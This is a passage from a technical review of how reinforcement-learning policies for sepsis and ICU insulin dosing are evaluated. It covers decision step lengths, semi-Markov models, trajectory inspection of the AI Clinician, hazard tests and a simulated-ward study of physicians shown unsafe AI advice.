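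This was a severe test of four-hour steps because decisions were 65 minutes apart on average, so each step combined between three and four of them. The policies trained on these steps were also tested with decisions every 10 minutes or at the random times, never every four hours. Part of the loss may therefore come from the change in schedule, and a hospital that consulted such a policy exactly every four hours might see a smaller loss. Policies trained on the original timings still did best when decisions came every 10 minutes, so their advantage did not depend entirely on being tested with the same random gaps.

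The random gaps between measurements were unrelated to the patient's condition. In a hospital, staff check unstable patients more often, so the timing indicates how ill a patient is. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is unrealistic, but they made it to keep the uncertainty about timing the same for every dataset. Long steps could do more damage in real records than in the simulator, because they discard the information in the timing. They could also do less damage, because a sepsis record has dozens of variables and the simulator had only a few. Some of those extra variables might show that a patient was deteriorating even after averaging had hidden a fall in blood pressure.

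The three learning methods were all *model-free*, which means they do not build an explicit model of how patients change. The AI Clinician's transition table is such a model, so the experiment did not cover its method. The experiment also used FQE as its only estimator. A preprint of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), explains that importance sampling works poorly with continuous doses like these insulin rates. Sepsis studies usually sort doses into levels and often use WIS. WIS can miss an error of this general kind, as the example of the 200 patients shows, but the experiment does not show how large WIS's errors would be.

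### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter steps should reduce both misalignments, because fewer readings and doses share a step. They also change the policy a program learns. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tried one-hour and four-hour steps on sepsis records, and Sun and Tang report that the one-hour steps significantly altered the policy.

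Sun and Tang compared four step lengths in a more controlled way, using the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They took each state from the step before the action and scaled the fluid doses to the length of the step. They trained some policies with a nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' choices and others with a neural network.

Sun and Tang scored every policy on test data with all four step lengths. Scoring each policy only on data with its own step length would be unfair, because an 80-hour record contains 80 one-hour decisions but only 10 eight-hour ones, so a policy with short steps has many more chances to differ from the clinicians. If the policy's step was longer than the data's, they repeated its chosen dose until its next decision. If it was shorter, the policy could choose only at the start of each step in the data, because the prepared data contained no intermediate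 readings, and they assumed that the choice held for the whole step.

The table gives results for the nearest-neighbour version. Scores are again survival percentages, compared with 94.09 for the clinicians.

| Policy's step | WIS (ESS), one-hour data | FQE, one-hour data | WIS (ESS), four-hour data | FQE, four-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (48) | 94.38 | 94.87 (163) | 95.30 |
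| 2 hours | 96.26 (47) | 96.87 | 94.87 (163) | 95.30 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (26) | 94.11 | 94.92 (162) | 95.30 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (50) | 93.38 | 94.37 (144) | 95.30 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and were the most stable overall, but the evidence for this is weak. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy has the highest WIS score but also the lowest ESS. The 95% intervals for the four WIS scores overlap heavily, and only the two-hour policy's interval, from 94.12 to 97.98, excludes the clinicians' value. On four-hour data, the four policies are almost indistinguishable. The ranking also changed when the neural network replaced the nearest-neighbour model in training.

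In seven of the eight cases in the table, the FQE estimate also lies outside its own reported 95% interval. For example, the one-hour policy scored 94.38 on one-hour data, with an interval from 94.69 to 94.90. The intervals come from resampling and are very narrow, so they are a poor guide to how wrong the estimates could be.

Researchers might prefer long steps because they can raise the ESS. For the one-hour policy, the ESS rose from 48 on one-hour data to 74, 163 and 341 as the test data's steps grew to two, four and eight hours. The estimate seems about seven times better supported on eight-hour data than on one-hour data, partly because longer steps hide differences between the policy and the clinicians. Quite different hourly doses can add up to the same eight-hour dose level.

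Sun and Tang had no simulator to provide the true value of each policy, and every test dataset was divided into steps. Their study can therefore show that the choice of step affects the estimates, but not which policy would be best for patients or whether the estimates contain the kind of error that Frost and colleagues found.

### Keeping the true intervals

Researchers can avoid fixed steps altogether with a *semi-Markov* model, which records the time between decisions. Each entry in the data contains a state $s$, an action $a$, the time $\Delta t$ until the next decision, the reward $r$ collected during that time, and the next state $s'$. The state can use every reading up to the decision and none after it, as in the last row of the vasopressor table. The learning target becomes

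$$y=r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s'),\qquad r=\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^{i}\,p_{i+1}$$

where $V(s')$ is the predicted value of the next state and $p_{i+1}$ is the reward in the corresponding unit of time after the decision. With a discount factor of 0.999 per minute, the program multiplies the value of the next state by 0.98 after a 20-minute gap and by 0.79 after four hours. An ordinary model with a discount factor of 0.95 per decision would multiply it by 0.95 in both cases.

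*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to adapt existing methods to account for the varying time between decisions. The first test used a small grid in which a program had to reach a goal worth 10 points. A single decision could move it one, two or four squares, and it lost a point if it crossed a certain row anywhere but the rightmost column. Ordinary methods counted every decision as one unit of time, so they misjudged how long each route took and accepted the penalty to reach the goal in what looked like less time. The semi-Markov versions found the best route.

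Fatemi and colleagues then studied warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting, using records of 28,444 patients from four randomised trials. Clinic visits were one day to three months apart, and 23 days apart on average. Dividing the records into days meant inventing a decision to keep the same dose for each day without a visit, or about 22 days out of 23. The policy trained on these daily records mostly recommended keeping the dose unchanged. A semi-Markov policy increased and decreased doses in a pattern much closer to the clinicians', with a slight bias towards increases.

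The semi-Markov policy also needed an estimate of what happened between visits. Its reward was the time a patient's clotting measurement spent in the target range, and Fatemi and colleagues assumed that the measurement changed in a straight line from one visit to the next. This is less drastic than inventing daily states and decisions, but the reward would still miss a week outside the range if no visit recorded it.

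A semi-Markov policy can also do harm between decisions, because each dose continues until someone next consults the policy. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) notes that some newer methods choose when to measure or treat next as well as the dose, but that existing methods do not explicitly guarantee safety throughout the time between interventions.

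To make this approach easier to study, *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions in 12,209 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. Because records of irregular care have no entry for a decision to leave a dose alone, Frost and Harris treated each glucose measurement as a decision. They chose these moments because staff would be most likely to ask a program for advice then. They looked for a change in the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or to shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. If the rate hardly changed, they recorded a decision to maintain it.

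If staff changed the insulin rate in the five minutes before measuring glucose, the change could be mistaken for a response to that measurement. Frost and Harris also removed rate changes of more than 5.5 units an hour from the decisions, so a policy learned from the data has no examples of the largest adjustments.

They trained conservative and implicit Q-learning on these data, each with an ordinary model and with a semi-Markov model. According to FQE, all four policies did better than the clinicians, and implicit Q-learning with the semi-Markov model did best. The two models led to different estimated returns even though they received identical readings and doses. The ordinary model used a discount factor of 0.95 per decision and the semi-Markov model used 0.999 per minute, which are equivalent only when decisions are about 51 minutes apart. Some of the difference may therefore come from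 how heavily each model discounts the future on average, rather than from how it handles irregular timing.

FQE was accurate for policies trained on the original timings in the diabetes simulator, but its accuracy can't be checked on the intensive-care data because the policies' true returns are unknown. Frost and Harris acknowledge that unmeasured confounding and FQE's errors on rare actions remain even when a dataset keeps the true intervals.

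## Clinicians reading predicted patient courses against the medical record

Hospital records cannot show a learned policy's true return, but a doctor can often tell when a prediction about an individual patient makes no sense. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) built a method on this kind of judgment in *Trajectory Inspection*. They tried it on their own replication of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, using that system's published code and 20,090 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III.

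The first step is to pick out patients for whom the model does something surprising. The next is to generate *rollouts*, the courses that the model predicts under the learned policy, and compare them with each patient's actual course and clinical notes. The last is to turn each suspicion into a question that can be answered using the whole dataset.

To generate a rollout, a program starts from one of the patient's recorded states, applies a dose chosen by the policy, and draws the next state at random from the transition table. It repeats the dosing and the draw until the patient reaches 90-day survival or death, or for at most 20 four-hour steps. Unlike Oberst and Sontag's counterfactual courses, a rollout doesn't try to preserve the chance factors that affected each patient, so it needs no assumption about the mechanism behind the transitions.

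Ji and colleagues searched for surprisingly aggressive advice by listing the 15 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action at most 1% of the time. To find surprisingly optimistic predictions, they ran five rollouts from the start of each test patient's course and looked for starting states where the predicted outcomes were much better than the real ones.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

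In one of the 15 states, patients had mostly normal measurements and a slightly raised white cell count. The training data contained 632 visits to this state. The doctors' most common choice, on 161 visits, was no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, which is about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

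Ji and colleagues read the notes of one patient, who was in intensive care after coronary bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, radiologists noted signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). After 24 hours she was awake and breathing without a ventilator, and doctors were giving her diuretics to remove fluid. She went home five days after the operation. The rollouts began at hour 20, after her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments. Restarting them at higher doses would probably have raised her risk of fluid overload.

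The predicted courses were also odd. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before discharge. Her predicted blood pressure also barely changed in the time step after the dose, although these drugs act within about half an hour.

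The patient may not have had sepsis. The published extracts from her notes don't mention an infection. The cohort included patients who had received antibiotics, had laboratory tests for infection and had a raised organ-failure score, and a patient can meet all of these criteria after heart surgery without having sepsis.

### A patient with lung cancer who always survived

The second patient had collapsed before admission. Scans showed fluid around his right lung and a large mass, which turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. Doctors drained more than a litre of fluid, gave him antibiotics for pneumonia, and began to reduce his vasopressors after 44 hours. Twelve days after the record used by the model ended, he moved to comfort care, a decision he made with his family and doctors. He died shortly afterwards.

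In all five rollouts, the patient was alive at 90 days. Two rollouts ended after four hours and another after 12, although the average intensive-care stay is 3.3 days. The policy could choose only doses of fluids and vasopressors, neither of which would have treated his tumour. The model also had little information about his other illnesses. The 2018 paper describes 48 variables, but Ji and colleagues found that the released code uses 47, omitting an index of other illnesses. The rule for excluding patients near the end of life did not apply to him, because it covers only deaths within 24 hours of the end of the record.

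His death alone is weak evidence against the model. If patients like him had an 80% chance of survival, a perfectly accurate model would still predict survival in all five rollouts about 33% of the time, and one in five of those patients would die. The very short courses were more suspicious, since both patients had them.

### Why the model discharged patients early

To check whether the policy or the transition table was responsible, Ji and colleagues generated rollouts under the clinicians' behaviour policy. If the table was accurate, these should have lasted about as long as real courses, but short courses were much more common in the rollouts. The lengths of real courses were roughly bell-shaped, with many reaching the 20-step limit, whereas the number of rollouts fell steadily as length increased.

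The cause was a shortcut in preparing the data. Each record stopped after 20 steps, even if the patient was still in intensive care, and the code then added a transition from the last state straight to 90-day survival or death. Ji and colleagues call this *censoring with terminal rewards*. The table doesn't track how many steps have passed, so it can't restrict these endings to step 20 and instead spreads them over the whole stay.

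For example, suppose 100 patients each remain in the same critical state for 20 steps, until their records end. Each patient contributes 19 transitions from the critical state back to itself and one to a final outcome. The table therefore gives a stay a 5% chance of ending at each step. In rollouts, 40% of stays would end within ten steps and 62% before step 20.

The average length would not reveal the problem. With a 5% chance of ending at each step, rollouts with no time limit last 20 steps on average, exactly as in the data. This match is automatic for any table built by counting. Let $n(s)$ be the number of times state $s$ occurs in the records, $m(s)$ the number of courses that start there, and $P(s',s)$ the proportion of transitions from $s'$ that lead to $s$. Then

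$$n(s)=m(s)+\sum_{s'}n(s')\,P(s',s)$$

If the rollouts start from the same mix of states as the training records and follow the clinicians' policy, their expected visits to each state satisfy the same equations as the visits in those records. The table will therefore reproduce the records' average length and death rate, apart from small differences caused by discarding rare actions, even if it predicts individual courses badly.

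This undermines a check in the 2019 reply by Komorowski and colleagues, who reported that simulated courses averaged 14.51 steps and real ones 14.42, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 3.75. The first standard deviation apparently describes differences between the averages of batches of 2,500 simulated courses, while the second describes differences between patients. The standard deviation of an average of 2,500 independent courses is 50 times smaller than that of single courses, so single simulated courses would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, about three times the real figure.

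Ji and colleagues also compared the actual and predicted chances of a course ending at each step. The model overestimated the chance before step 20 and missed the jump at step 20, when every remaining course ended. Adding the step number to the state would let the table learn when courses end, but it would spread the same data over up to 20 times as many states.

### An aggressive treatment with six survivors

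The recommendation for the heart surgery patient was based on only six patients who had received that combination. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the most common treatment. If the true survival rate was 92% with either treatment, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is little evidence that the aggressive treatment is better. The program does not account for sample size when it compares actions, and with up to 25 actions in each state, it is likely to find a rare one whose few patients happened to do well.

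In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. But in the code that Ji and colleagues followed, the filter removes an action only if doctors took it fewer than five times in a given state, so an action taken six times in 632 visits passed.

The problem was common. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors had been least likely to choose the action the policy recommended. These states accounted for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. On average, doctors had taken the recommended action 6.4 times per state and their most common action 154.5 times. The most common action involved no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

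### Survivors who left on a vasopressor

The last suspicion was about patients who left intensive care while still on a vasopressor. The table below covers only courses in which the patient survived to 90 days. As before, a large dose is one in the upper half of non-zero doses.

| Courses ending in survival | On a vasopressor at the end | On a large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, discharged (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
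| Training records, cut off at 20 steps (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Rollouts under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Each action records the highest vasopressor dose in a four-hour interval. If doctors stopped the drug early in a patient's last interval, the data would still show a discharge on that dose. Records cut off at 20 steps add more of these apparent discharges. Ji and colleagues suggest that the program then treated a rare artefact as a way for patients to survive.

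Heavier vasopressor use is unlikely to explain a figure of 52.8%. A policy that uses more vasopressor than doctors did will have more patients on one at the end, but the original AI Clinician policy had patients on a vasopressor only about 30% of the time.

### What a reviewer can misjudge

Komorowski and colleagues objected to "proof-by-example" when Jeter and colleagues criticised their system on the basis of one patient. Trajectory inspection largely avoids this objection because its evidence comes from counts across the dataset, and the two patients only suggested what to count. Those patients can't show how often a policy gives bad advice, since Ji and colleagues chose them from the extremes. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of decisions.

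In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians rated simulated courses of patients on ECMO, in random order and without knowing which model had produced them. The average score for clinical plausibility was 4.10 out of 5. However, a course can be plausible for patients in general and still be wrong about what a particular treatment would do. Zhao similarly points out that explanations of a policy's advice can sound reasonable without reflecting cause and effect.

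Reviewers can also reject good advice because it is unfamiliar. Searching for surprisingly aggressive treatments makes this more likely because it selects large departures from current practice. The case against the advice for the heart surgery patient was strong because it rested on more than an unusual dose. She had signs of fluid in her lungs, there was no clear reason to raise her blood pressure, and the supporting data came from six people.

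The notes also contain hindsight. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to judge the care in written cases, and randomly varied whether they learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. For a patient with abdominal pain, 44% considered the care adequate after a bad outcome, compared with 88% after a good one and 84% when they weren't told. Doctors who read about a bad outcome also rated its likelihood higher, at 32% compared with 15% among those told nothing. Knowing the outcome made no difference in a case where the care had been excellent.

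In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions out of 10. The case descriptions were the same except for the outcome. Decisions followed by a bad outcome averaged 5.25, and those followed by a good outcome averaged 6.26.

The lung cancer patient's notes could have had this effect, because they include a diagnosis and a decision about comfort care that came after the model's first prediction. A fairer review would show doctors the notes only up to the moment of the recommendation, record their judgement, and then reveal the rest. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology* warns of the opposite problem, that incomplete notes can lead reviewers to underestimate harm.

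### Showing experts the records that matter most

Trajectory inspection needs a model that can generate rollouts. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and weighted importance sampling (WIS) produce an estimate without one, so Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed that experts review the records on which the estimate depends most. The influence of record $j$ is the change in the estimated value when that record is removed:

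$$I_j=\hat V_{-j}-\hat V$$

For FQE, each record is a single transition. For WIS it is a patient's whole course, with weight $w_j$ and return $G_j$, and the formula becomes

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\,\bigl(\hat V-G_j\bigr)$$

where $W$ is the sum of all the weights. Suppose one patient has a weight of 1,000 and a return of 100, and the other 999 patients each have a weight of 1 and an average return of 50. The WIS estimate is about 75, and without that one patient it would be 50. The effective sample size (ESS) would show that the estimate depends on very few people, but the influence calculation also identifies whose chart to read.

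Gottesman and colleagues flag any transition that changes the FQE estimate by more than 5% and ask an expert whether it looks like a typical response to treatment. They conclude without an expert that the policy can't be evaluated if the data contain no example of the recommended action near the state that follows a flagged transition.

They tested these rules on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the policy's true value. When the method flagged nothing, the estimated value was within 1% of the true value. When it flagged a sequence that led to a state with no relevant data, the error was 38%. In two other experiments, it flagged transitions for an expert to judge. The error was 8% in the experiment where these transitions were typical of treated patients and 23% in the one where they were extreme outliers.

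The researchers then applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, evaluating a policy that recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar states. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions used for evaluation. One, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sharp fall in blood pressure that doctors had not treated. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so an intensive-care doctor judged the reading to be an error or a harmless brief dip. In another, a patient suddenly deteriorated but treatment appeared only in the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the records, the method no longer flagged either transition.

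Influence analysis is much less useful when a bias affects many patients by a small amount. In the earlier example of a useless drug, 84 of the 100 untreated patients survived, because doctors had mostly left the healthier patients untreated. Removing any one untreated patient changes the estimated survival without the drug by less than one percentage point, so the method would flag nobody, although the true survival rate is 75%.

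The estimate can also use clinicians' judgement directly. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), experts state what they think would have happened under a different treatment, which fills gaps in the data where doctors rarely tried it. Adding these opinions as if they were extra patients would distort the mix of states, so the method uses a modified form of importance sampling. Mandyam and Tang (2024), in *CANDOR*, found that inaccurate opinions can make the estimate worse than using none. Expert opinions are also expensive, and Mandyam (2025), in *APRIL*, replaced them with predictions from large language models. This improved most estimates, but the gains were limited.

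### Changing the patient's measurements

Some tests of whether a policy makes clinical sense don't require anyone to read charts. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) uses *counterfactual clinical audits*, which alter patients' recorded measurements and check whether the policy's doses change in the direction that sepsis guidelines recommend. The paper is on the programme of the American Medical Informatics Association's November 2026 symposium.

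Ren and Liao compared two models trained on MIMIC-III. One was a Decision Transformer that learned to imitate doctors and received the patient's previous doses as input. The other, their own design, used conservative Q-learning and did not receive previous doses. The Decision Transformer predicted doctors' doses much more accurately, with a squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Its FQE value was also slightly higher, at 65.29 (reported uncertainty 1.10) against 63.43 (0.84).

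For the main audit, they set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels and left everything else unchanged. Rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. As lactate rose, the second program increased treatment by about 10%. The imitator reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels and by less at the highest. In another audit, blood pressure fell either alone or while heart rate and lactate rose. Only the second program raised vasopressor doses more steeply when all three worsened.

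In Ren and Liao's explanation, doctors withdraw treatment from dying patients, who often have very high lactate, and the imitator learned this as a rule. They call the fault *toxic mimicry*. This is plausible, but the data don't identify patients in comfort care, so the study can't confirm it. The programs also differed in both their training method and their access to previous doses, and either difference could be responsible. The lactate audit measured the combined size of the fluid and vasopressor doses, so it doesn't directly support the paper's claim that the imitator reduced vasopressors.

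The altered patients may also be unrealistic. A patient's other measurements would rarely stay the same if lactate were extremely high, and the imitator's inputs included previous doses that doctors had chosen for a different lactate level. Its strange response could therefore be an extrapolation error that seldom affects real patients. A third audit added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and scored policies higher when their doses changed less. But kidney function can matter when doctors decide how much fluid to give, and a policy whose doses did not depend on the patient at all would get a perfect score.

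Unlike chart review, these audits can cover every patient in a dataset and are not affected by hindsight. Ren and Liao present them as a safety screen that a policy must pass before trials in patients, and they accept that passing does not show benefit. Failing is also inconclusive, because a policy that had found a real improvement on the guidelines could fail.

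## Hazard tests of the AI Clinician and clinicians given unsafe advice

An audit that varies lactate or blood pressure shows how a policy's doses respond in general, but it can miss dangerous advice for a particular kind of patient. Safety engineers usually start by listing the ways a system could injure someone, then check how often each one occurs. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the AI Clinician. The system's developers worked with safety engineers from the University of York.

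The AI Clinician only advises doctors, so a dangerous recommendation affects a patient only if a doctor accepts it. The developers' group later tested this safeguard too by giving doctors dangerous advice in a simulated ward.

### Four ways to get the dose wrong

Festor and colleagues followed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which links each hazard at the bedside to a requirement for the model, and each requirement to evidence that the model meets it. Engineers define a constraint, test the model against it, change the model and test again. The results can go into a *safety case*, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) describe in *Artificial intelligence in health care* as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

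The AI Clinician controls two treatments, and a patient can receive too much or too little of either. Clinical experts defined four hazards from these possibilities. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. MAP is mean arterial pressure, and both pressures are in mm Hg.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
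|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| MAP 55 or lower, CVP 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| MAP 75 or higher, CVP 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician policy would have made 20,079, which is 7% fewer, and a retrained version 18,929, which is 12% fewer. (The rows of the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the clinicians' total. One decision can fall under two hazards, but a misprint is also possible.)

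The original policy did significantly better than clinicians on three of the hazards, but the difference was not significant for low MAP with low CVP. The p-values probably overstate the evidence because the test treated every decision as independent, although a patient whose blood pressure stays low contributes several similar decisions in a row.

### Were the clinicians' decisions unsafe?

Untreated low blood pressure accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so the overall comparison depends largely on whether leaving it untreated was a mistake. Festor and colleagues trained models to predict when clinicians would make each type of unsafe decision. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated if the patient had a low organ-failure score, low lactate and no sedation. They may have been tolerating a low reading in someone otherwise fairly well.

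There are other innocent explanations. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors raise blood pressure on purpose to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. Some dying patients remained in the data despite the exclusions, and their untreated low blood pressure counts against the doctors in the comparison.

Timing probably favours the policy as well. Its recommendation applies to the same time step as the low reading, while a doctor has to notice the reading and a nurse has to prepare the drug. If treatment starts in the next step, the doctor's decision can count as unsafe even though the response was prompt.

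Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed cut-offs for low or high blood pressure and that CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume. They repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure cut-offs and found the same pattern, so the result probably doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. But these comparisons don't show why a doctor chose to wait.

### A penalty of 30 points

To make the policy safer, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever clinicians in the training data had made one of the unsafe decisions. They chose 30 by trial and error so that the penalty would be large enough to change the policy.

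If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, as in the 2018 study, a 30-point penalty equals a change of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. Ignoring discounting, the program should then choose an unsafe action only if the estimated survival benefit is larger than that. Seven penalties total 210 points, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death, so repeated penalties can outweigh survival, much as repeated small rewards could in the vasopressin study.

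The same hazards were used for retraining and testing, and the counts come from the training records. A fall in those counts shows that the penalty changed the policy's recommendations, but it is not independent evidence that patients would be safer.

The retrained policy also made only 6% fewer unsafe recommendations than the original. One likely reason is that the AI Clinician groups patients into states. If the retrained version kept the 750 states, patients with blood pressures of 52 and 60 could share a state and receive the same dose, even though the hazard applies to only one of them. A separate check of each recommendation against the patient's own blood pressure could have blocked every decision on the list.

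The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. But the first hazard applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty, whether or not it restores blood pressure. A patient with a MAP of 45 on a token dose would count as safely treated.

### Estimated values of 99.5, 90 and 0

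In off-policy evaluation (OPE), the median value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained policy and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues concluded that the penalties had improved safety without significantly compromising performance.

These values do not make sense together on a scale from −100 to +100. Without discounting, the policy's value of 99.5 means that one patient in 400 would die, and the clinicians' value of 0 means that half their patients died. Habli and colleagues put 90-day mortality for such patients at about 20%, which would give the clinicians a value of about 60. Discounting would bring that figure closer to zero, but it would also lower the policy's value, since survival after a full-length course was worth only 84.3 in the 2018 study. The penalties can't explain the clinicians' low value either, because Festor and colleagues say that the clinicians'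 value does not include penalties.

The drop from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret because the two policies were scored with different rewards. The retrained policy loses points for each hazard, so its value could fall even if just as many patients survived. About one penalty for every three patients would alone explain the 9.5-point loss, as would almost five more deaths per 100 patients. Scoring both policies with the original reward would separate these explanations.

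The number of hazards makes the small drop harder to believe. If the cohort was about the same size as in 2018, with 17,083 admissions, the retrained policy made 1.1 unsafe recommendations per admission. That would subtract about 33 points per admission before discounting. The drop might be small because the policy kept patients out of dangerous conditions, or because the estimate depends mostly on patients who were rarely in them.

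Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a poor measure of safety here. It gave the original policy almost the highest possible value, even though the policy made 20,079 recommendations that its own developers classed as unsafe. Either those recommendations do little harm, in which case counting them is a weak test of safety, or the estimate did not capture the harm.

The estimate could easily have missed this problem. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in less severely ill patients, so the estimate could have the same bias as the one for the zero-drug policy. Festor and colleagues chose not to estimate patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions because of the difficulties of off-policy evaluation, but those difficulties apply equally to the three values they reported.

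### Hazards outside the list

The recommendation for the heart surgery patient in the chart review passes all four tests, despite the signs of fluid in her lungs. The recommended doses, 212 ml of fluid an hour and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, are below the limits for overdosing, and she would have received both treatments. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs among the hazards that a fully developed system should also cover.

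Habli and colleagues identified another danger in 2020. The AI Clinician bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose from one interval to the next. None of the four hazard tests can detect this, because each covers a single decision.

Engineers can add rules for both problems, but only if they have thought of each hazard and have the data to detect it. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath, which electronic records do not capture. A program might recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly swollen with it, and the doctor would have to catch the mistake.

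### Doctors given dangerous advice in a simulated ward

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 intensive-care physicians to see how well they would do this. Each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

The physicians first chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (norepinephrine) for the next hour. They then saw advice that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI system's, and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They had been told that the system had done well on past records and had not been tested prospectively. They learned only afterwards that the advice was invented.

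Each physician received six recommendations. Four, including the first, were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a very large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
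| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml an hour | 40 ml an hour |
| Average change in noradrenaline dose | 0.01 µg/kg/min | 0.08 µg/kg/min |

The physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe treatments go ahead, about six of them without asking for a second opinion. The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that figure includes cases where the physician asked for a second opinion without stopping the treatment.

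The simulation included no senior colleagues, so the 92% is accurate only if a senior colleague would have caught the error. That is likely but not certain, because physicians with at least five years' intensive-care experience stopped only 83% of unsafe treatments themselves. Less experienced physicians stopped 79%, not a significant difference, but were much more likely to ask for help (70% compared with 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might need access to senior advice when using some of these tools.

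Colleagues can also persuade physicians to let unsafe treatment continue. Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had wanted to stop the treatment agreed to let it continue, and none switched from continuing it to stopping it.

Stopping a treatment is also not the same as being unaffected by the advice. Festor and colleagues measured its influence with the formula

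$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A physician who plans a noradrenaline dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min, sees advice of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. The physician has rejected the advice but increased the planned dose by 80%. Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but noradrenaline doses changed much more after unsafe advice, probably because the advised doses were further from what the physicians had planned. The most influenced physicians tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection.

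The 83% is probably higher than it would be for a real system's mistakes. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and physicians had no time pressure and only one decision to make for each patient. In pilot tests, doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so specialists could readily recognise most of the errors. In a dermatology study where the errors were presumably less obvious, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI system's wrong advice.

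### What explanations added

Developers often suggest that explanations will help doctors spot bad advice. Every recommendation in the simulation came with four explanations: how much higher the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the most important patient features, and the most influential training examples.

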